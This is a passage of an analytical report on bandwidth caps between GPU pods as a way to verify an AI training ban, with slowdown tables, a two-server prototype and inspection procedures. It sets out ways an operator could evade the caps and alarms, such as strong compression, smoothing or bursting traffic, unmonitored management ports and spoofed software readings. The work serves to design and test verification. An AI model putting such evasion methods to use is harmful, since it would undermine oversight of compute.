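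Ansari repeated the doubt in April 2026, citing models with up to 10 billion parameters that start-ups had trained over ordinary internet connections. He also said that nobody had published a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart had calculated a limit for AI inference in 2024, but there is still no such analysis for scientific computing.

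The objection holds for generous caps. Ansari describes a proposal, which began with a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to limit communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 GB/s. If that limit applied to each chip, a 72-chip rack could send about 72 GB/s. Ordinary data-parallel training would be about nine times slower. DiLoCo would still run at full speed if the racks exchanged 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers once every 24 steps, because it would then need only 7 GB/s (own calculations).

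A hundredfold reduction in communication isn't enough to get around a cap of 1 Gb/s per rack, because the dense reference run would still need 6.7 GB/s and would take 54 times as long as without the cap. Using 500 local steps and 4-bit numbers reduces communication 2,000-fold, and the run would then take 2.7 times as long. Later combinations of methods have therefore justified the doubts about this cap. With a cap of 1 MB/s, the run would take 340 times as long even with the 2,000-fold reduction (own calculations). A violator would then need further savings that nobody has demonstrated with hundreds of copies.

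The warning about splitting a run into small tasks applies only to some kinds of training. Generating answers in reinforcement learning, or a teacher model's texts for distillation, consists of small tasks that don't depend on each other. In pretraining, copies of the model have to combine what they learn, and a cap restricts the traffic this requires.

Critics sometimes rebut a broader claim than supporters of caps make. Lucid Computing says only that its design deters pretraining of models larger than the pods can serve, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that caps mainly help to distinguish training from inference. Even these narrower claims depend on how low the cap is. At 1 Gb/s and without effective random routing, training a model spread over many racks could be only three to eight times slower if activations compress as well at 60 trillion parameters as they have at 8 billion.

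Both sides want to combine caps with other checks, though they favour different ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on total computation, but this is hard to apply in a data centre that serves customers. At half its assumed peak speed, a rack processing prompts all year performs about 1.1e25 operations, more than the same rack would in a year of training (own calculation). A simple counter set low enough to prevent training would therefore also stop the service. To avoid this, the chip would have to record which operations contributed to a new model. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design that does this with a chain of digital receipts, but they expect it to need several years of research.

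Recomputing a sample of answers would help detect more of the training that a cap does not stop. Each round of reinforcement learning changes the model, so the updated model's answers would no longer match those of the model the operator had declared. The operator would also find it hard to pass off training inside a pod as answering customers. But the verifier would need access to the model and to some of the traffic, which a cap does not require.

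Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest pairing the cap with other measurements from the chips. Ansari reports that programs using data such as power consumption and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator wasn't trying to disguise it.

One advantage of the cap is that it could be introduced sooner than counters built into chips. Ansari rates limits built into a data centre's network as achievable in the near term, while the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. If an agreement began soon, inspectors would have to rely on network limits, inspections and recomputation for most of a decade.

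## Fixing the number and testing it

The table below combines the earlier results for four caps on the link out of a 72-GPU rack. Every row is for the reference run of 1e27 operations on 440 racks, which takes 90 days without a cap.

The columns for ordinary and low-communication training assume a dense model that fits in one rack and batches of 64 million tokens. Ordinary training sends 16-bit gradients at every step, and low-communication training sends 4-bit values every 100 or 500 steps. The pipeline columns use the 60-trillion-parameter model from Lucid Computing. Each copy of that model takes up 36 racks, copies exchange 4-bit values every 500 steps, and there is no random routing. All columns assume that racks send data while they compute and that a server not subject to the cap adds up the results. A slowdown of 1 means the cap has no effect. For a model that fits in one rack, the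 maximum slowdown is 440 (own calculations).

| Cap per rack, each direction | Ordinary training | Low-communication, 100 steps | Low-communication, 500 steps | Pipeline, uncompressed | Pipeline, compressed 100-fold | What the rack can serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gb/s | 215 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | Text and images |
| 1 Gb/s | 440 | 13 | 2.7 | 230 | 3.4 | Text and images |
| 100 Mb/s | 440 | 130 | 27 | 2,300 | 34 | Text; image input at 20 to 40% of full speed |
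| 8 Mb/s | 440 | 440 | 340 | 28,000 | 420 | Text at up to 70% of full speed; few images |

MIRI's draft agreement counts servers as one group for registration if the links between them are faster than 25 Gb/s, the figure in the first row. A cap at that speed would not slow low-communication training. It would slow ordinary training by a factor of 215, but only by a factor of about 37 if the violator used far larger batches (own calculation).

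Under a 100 Mb/s cap, the reference run takes 33 years with 100 local steps and almost seven years with 500. Text with its usual overhead needs 5 to 6 MB/s, about half of the 12.5 MB/s the cap allows.

A cap of about 27 Mb/s (3.4 MB/s) comes closest to slowing every kind of training 100-fold while leaving text at full speed, though no cap in the table does both. It slows training with 500 local steps by a factor of 100 and the compressed pipeline by a factor of about 125. If the operator sends text as compact token numbers, which takes 1.4 MB/s, the cap allows more than twice the bandwidth needed. With unchanged software, the rack would reach only 55 to 70% of its full speed (own calculations).

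Smaller pods would ease this conflict. A pod with half as many chips reads and writes half as much text, but in data-parallel training it must still send a full set of model values at every exchange. With 36-GPU pods, text would need at most 3 MB/s (24 Mb/s) even with unchanged software, which fits under the 27 Mb/s cap (own calculation). But the pod boundary would then cut through the rack's fast links.

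The table leaves out reinforcement learning, which a 100 Mb/s cap slows by a factor of two at most.

### How the slowdown changes with the assumptions

In data-parallel training, the slowdown is proportional to the number of bits per value and inversely proportional to the number of local steps, the batch size and the cap. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for low-communication training at 100 Mb/s (own calculations).

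| Assumption changed | Slowdown at 100 Mb/s |
|---|---|
| None (100 local steps, 4 bits, 64 million tokens per batch) | 130 |
| 24 local steps | 440 |
| 500 local steps | 27 |
| 16 bits per value | 440 |
| 0.22 bits per value, in both directions | 7 |
| 17 million tokens per batch | 440 |
| Best batch size for the violator | 23 |
| 1e26 operations on 44 racks | 20 to 29 |
| 1e28 operations on 4,400 racks | 620 to 910 |

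In the last two rows, the run stays at 90 days and the batch grows with total computation, at the two rates that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give. The smaller run matters if an agreement forbids training above 1e26 operations. A violator could finish a forbidden run of that size in five to seven years at 100 Mb/s, compared with 11 years on a single rack.

The row for the best batch size is less worrying than it looks, because the violator would need 23 times as much training text. Better compression is a more realistic danger, though nobody has shown that a server can send the average back to hundreds of copies at 0.22 bits per value, the rate the Covenant run used for uploads.

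Combining several improvements would also multiply their effects. With 500 local steps and 0.22 bits in both directions, each rack would need only 18 MB/s. A cap of 100 Mb/s would then slow the run by a factor of 1.5, and a cap of 8 Mb/s by a factor of 18 (own calculations).

### The two-server prototype

These slowdowns all come from formulas. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the underlying idea on real GPUs, but only on two Microsoft Azure servers, each with two A100s, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. The GPUs inside each server exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed in a well-equipped A100 server, so the difference in speed between inside and outside links was much smaller than in a real pod.

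A small program on each server read the network counters and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic passed a threshold. The table shows traffic between servers for each type of work, excluding the initial loading of the models.

| Work | Model | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, dense model | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Ordinary training, mixture of experts | Mixtral 3.7B | 2 to 3 GB/s |
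| DiLoCo, 500 local steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Answering in text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Wan2.2 | Less than for images |

Videos caused less traffic than images because the GPUs spent much longer computing each one. Ordinary training caused at least 200,000 times as much traffic as serving text, and still around 3,000 times as much as images did at their peak (own calculations).

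In the DiLoCo run, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and almost all of it came in bursts with gaps between them. An alarm set at 1 MB/s caught these bursts easily, which is good evidence that a simple alarm can detect basic DiLoCo. But the violator in this test did not try to smooth or compress the traffic, although both techniques were already public.

Spreading the traffic evenly over time would not have been enough to hide the run. Sending 10 TB at 2 GB/s takes about 1.4 hours. If the DiLoCo run lasted equally long, its 100 GB averaged 20 MB/s, which is 20 times the alarm threshold of 1 MB/s. Adding strong compression would have changed the result. At 0.22 bits per value, an exchange for a model with 8 billion parameters is only 220 MB. The violator could spread each exchange over several minutes and make nine an hour without triggering either this alarm or the prototype's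 second alarm, which is set at 2 GB per hour (own calculations).

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also propose 1 MB/s as a hard limit that holds data back instead of only reporting it. They expect this to keep forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time. That is right for ordinary training, which would take about 2,000 times as long at this speed. But by the estimate above, the DiLoCo run would take only about 20 times as long, well short of the hundredfold slowdown they give as an example of a prohibitive one (own calculations).

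### Why the 1 MB/s limit needs scaling

For a server with two GPUs, a limit of 1 MB/s is 4 Mb/s per GPU. For a rack of 72 GPUs, the same limit is 0.11 Mb/s per GPU, which is 36 times stricter. The rack needs 1.4 MB/s to serve text at full speed, so a 1 MB/s limit would slow it down. A busy rack would also set off the hourly alarm, because it would reach 2 GB in 24 minutes (own calculations).

Multiplying the limit by the number of GPUs doesn't solve the problem. The resulting limit of 36 MB/s per rack would slow low-communication training by a factor of 47 with 100 local steps but only 9 with 500 (own calculation). Text also needs less bandwidth than that.

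The prototype's inference traffic is also a poor guide to that of a commercial service, because its GPUs were so lightly loaded. In the text test, they received one request every two seconds and generated about 500 words in reply to each. That is roughly 170 tokens per second per GPU, a sixtieth of the rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume for production systems (own calculation).

They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds largely by looking at graphs of these experiments, and would prefer to calculate limits without running every kind of work first. For real clusters, they suggest a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s between servers, which an operator with unusual needs could negotiate upwards. A rack serving text at full speed needs 11 Mb/s even if it sends tokens as compact numbers, so most large services would have to negotiate a higher limit (own calculation).

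Operators have a reason to exaggerate how much bandwidth they need. A data centre could pad its traffic during a trial period and then ask for a higher cap. The verifier should therefore calculate the bandwidth needed from the declared model and the number and type of chips, and use measured traffic only as a check.

### Hard limits, alarms and total volume

Unlike a hard limit, an alarm is useful only if someone investigates it. The response can be fairly slow for training runs that last months. If all 440 racks ran at full speed for a week before inspectors arrived, they would complete only 8% of the reference run (own calculation). An alarm also allows occasional legitimate bursts, such as loading a model.

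The prototype's alarm checked the speed only every 15 seconds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a violator could send data between checks. At 16 bits per parameter, all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model would cross their 100 Gb/s link in 1.3 seconds (own calculation). Checking every millisecond would be expensive to build. A cheaper solution is a counter that adds up every byte, because a burst between readings still raises the total. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also consider alarms on volume much more reliable than alarms on momentary speed.

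A hard limit also needs an averaging time. Lucid Computing averages its 1 Gb/s over 60 seconds, which allows a burst of 7.5 GB. Averaged over a day, the same limit would allow 10.8 TB at once, enough to load a 6-trillion-parameter model without waiting. The longer period would help a violator little. It would let them exchange results in short bursts instead of a steady stream, but a steady stream takes no extra time if the chips keep computing, so bursts would make the run at most twice as fast (own calculations).

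Steady traffic is harder for an alarm to detect. In Streaming DiLoCo, the pods exchange fragments of the model at different times, and a violator could avoid bursts by spreading each transfer over the time until the next one. A rack training this way under a 1 Gb/s cap would send 125 MB/s continuously without exceeding the limit. The verifier can still recognise it from the total traffic. Over 90 days, a rack serving text at full speed receives 11 to 47 TB, depending on overhead, while the dense reference run with 500 local steps would require each rack to send and receive about 2,600 TB (own calculations).

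The parties could therefore combine a fairly loose speed limit with a strict limit on volume. Suppose each rack may send and receive at up to 1 Gb/s, but no more than 1 TB a day in each direction. A text service with ordinary overhead uses about half of that daily volume. An operator could also serve images at full speed for several hours a day. For low-communication training, the volume limit amounts to a steady 93 Mb/s, so the reference run would be about 145 times slower with 100 local steps and 29 times slower with 500 (own calculations).

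Racks that serve images all day would need a separate allowance of about 5 TB a day. Loading a 6 TB model would also exceed the daily volume, so it would need its own route.

### What the verifier has to confirm

A bandwidth cap fails if data can leave through a link it doesn't cover. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a procedure in which the operator has to confirm that the monitoring covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. Their prototype monitored only the main network connection and the links inside the servers. They say a complete system would also have to monitor every other network port, including management ports.

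This is harder in a modern rack, which uses several networks. NVIDIA uses NVLink to join the 72 GPUs inside a GB200 rack, InfiniBand to connect racks for training, and Ethernet for storage, management and outside connections. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes a separate management network with some 1 Gb/s ports. One forgotten 1 Gb/s port would double what a rack can send under a 1 Gb/s cap, or allow 11 times as much under a 100 Mb/s cap (own calculation). Inspection is simplest if the operator unplugs all the InfiniBand cables and routes all other traffic, including management, through one limiter.

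The verifier also has to trust the device that measures or limits the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their software version is trivial to spoof because it runs on the operator's own computers. They suggest using security chips to sign the readings, which would make them harder to fake. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the supply of network equipment so that nobody can replace an approved slow cable with a faster one.

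Lucid Computing proposes that two sides that distrust each other each build their own limiter, and that the operator install the two one after the other. Data then has to pass through both, so each side can rely on its own device even if the other's is faulty or rigged. This suits a bandwidth cap particularly well because a limiter only has to count bytes, which it can do even when the data is encrypted. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends keeping the security-critical parts as small as possible and not relying on tamper-evident seals alone.

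The engineering company Amodo Design has built a hardware prototype. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit the bandwidth of individual trays, the servers that slide into a rack. They consider its success further support for the idea but give no measurements. A DPU is a programmable network processor that handles traffic before it reaches a server's main processor. NVIDIA's GB200 design already has one in each tray for the Ethernet network, so operators might be able to add a limit without installing new equipment. However, this limit would not restrict the InfiniBand links, and the operator would still control the DPUs unless the verifier secured them.

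Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of a related device, which records a short digital fingerprint of everything that crosses a link. A verifier could later use the fingerprints to check whether a data centre's reported work matches its traffic. A BlueField-3 DPU could fingerprint at most 162 Gb/s, too slow for the 400 Gb/s link Amodo wanted to cover. A server with 32 processor cores could keep up with that link when the data came in large packets, but Amodo doubts that one server per link would be acceptable where there are more than 10,000 links. A cap would make fingerprinting much easier, since a link limited to 1 Gb/s carries less than a hundredth of the traffic the DPU could handle.

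Inspectors also need to check the pods themselves. Lucid Computing wants them to open the GPU servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, then rely on cameras, locked enclosures and random visits. Inspectors should also check memory and storage against the declared amounts, and rule out other ways of getting data in or out of a pod.

Random visits can be quite effective at detecting large violations. If an operator bypassed the limiter on 100 of 440 racks, inspectors who opened ten randomly chosen racks a month would have a 93% chance of finding at least one bypassed rack in the first month (own calculation), assuming they recognised the bypass when they saw it.

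### Testing at the right scale

A small test can be misleading even with modern hardware, because the bandwidth each pod needs depends on the speed of the whole cluster. Suppose a team runs DiLoCo on eight servers with eight H100s each, using 100 local steps, 4-bit values and batches of 4 million tokens. Each server would need about 40 Mb/s, so a cap of 100 Mb/s per server would not slow the run. The same cap on each rack slows the reference run by a factor of 130. To reproduce that slowdown, the team would have to lower the cap to about 0.3 Mb/s per server (own calculations).

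Such a test would show whether the formula predicts the slowdown correctly and whether a skilled team can get around the limiter, but it couldn't show how well a model learns when 440 copies of it train and rarely exchange data.

Testing permitted uses requires at least one full rack under real customer demand. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a study of devices that record a data centre's traffic, Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on existing hardware used only to serve models. It makes sense to test a cap on such hardware first too, because this would show early whether ordinary services reach the limit.

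Sarbakysh and Moskvin list better hardware as their first next step, followed by attempts to defeat the system and a search for the worst cases of both training and inference. Lucid Computing said in August 2026 that it was building a version of its design for others to attack on a partner's cluster over the following months. The most useful result would be a measurement of how much training slows for a team that combines rare exchanges, strong compression and smooth traffic, since the two-server prototype tested only rare exchanges.

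### When to recalculate

Traffic from permitted services can outgrow a cap quickly. Between 2024 and 2026, the text-reading speed researchers assumed for each GPU rose about thirtyfold. Part of that increase came from new chips, so traffic from an existing rack should grow more slowly. Still, a cap with only a twofold margin could become too tight within a year, so a review every six months seems sensible.

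Progress in training methods can require a lower cap. If a large run succeeds with 1,000 local steps instead of 500, the cap has to fall by half to keep the same slowdown. A demonstration of strong compression in both directions, a demonstration of DiLoCo with hundreds of copies, or a new generation of hardware should therefore trigger an immediate review. If racks became twice as fast, 220 of them could complete the reference run in 90 days, and no cap could slow a model that fits in one rack by more than a factor of 220. Each rack would also need twice the bandwidth for text (own calculations).

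If generating text needs more bandwidth than the training limit allows, the parties would do better to shrink the pods than to raise the cap.

Lucid Computing advises recalculating the cap from current chips, model designs and declared storage. The parties should agree on the formula and on who may apply it before the first cap takes effect, because operators will resist a lower cap once their services depend on the old one.
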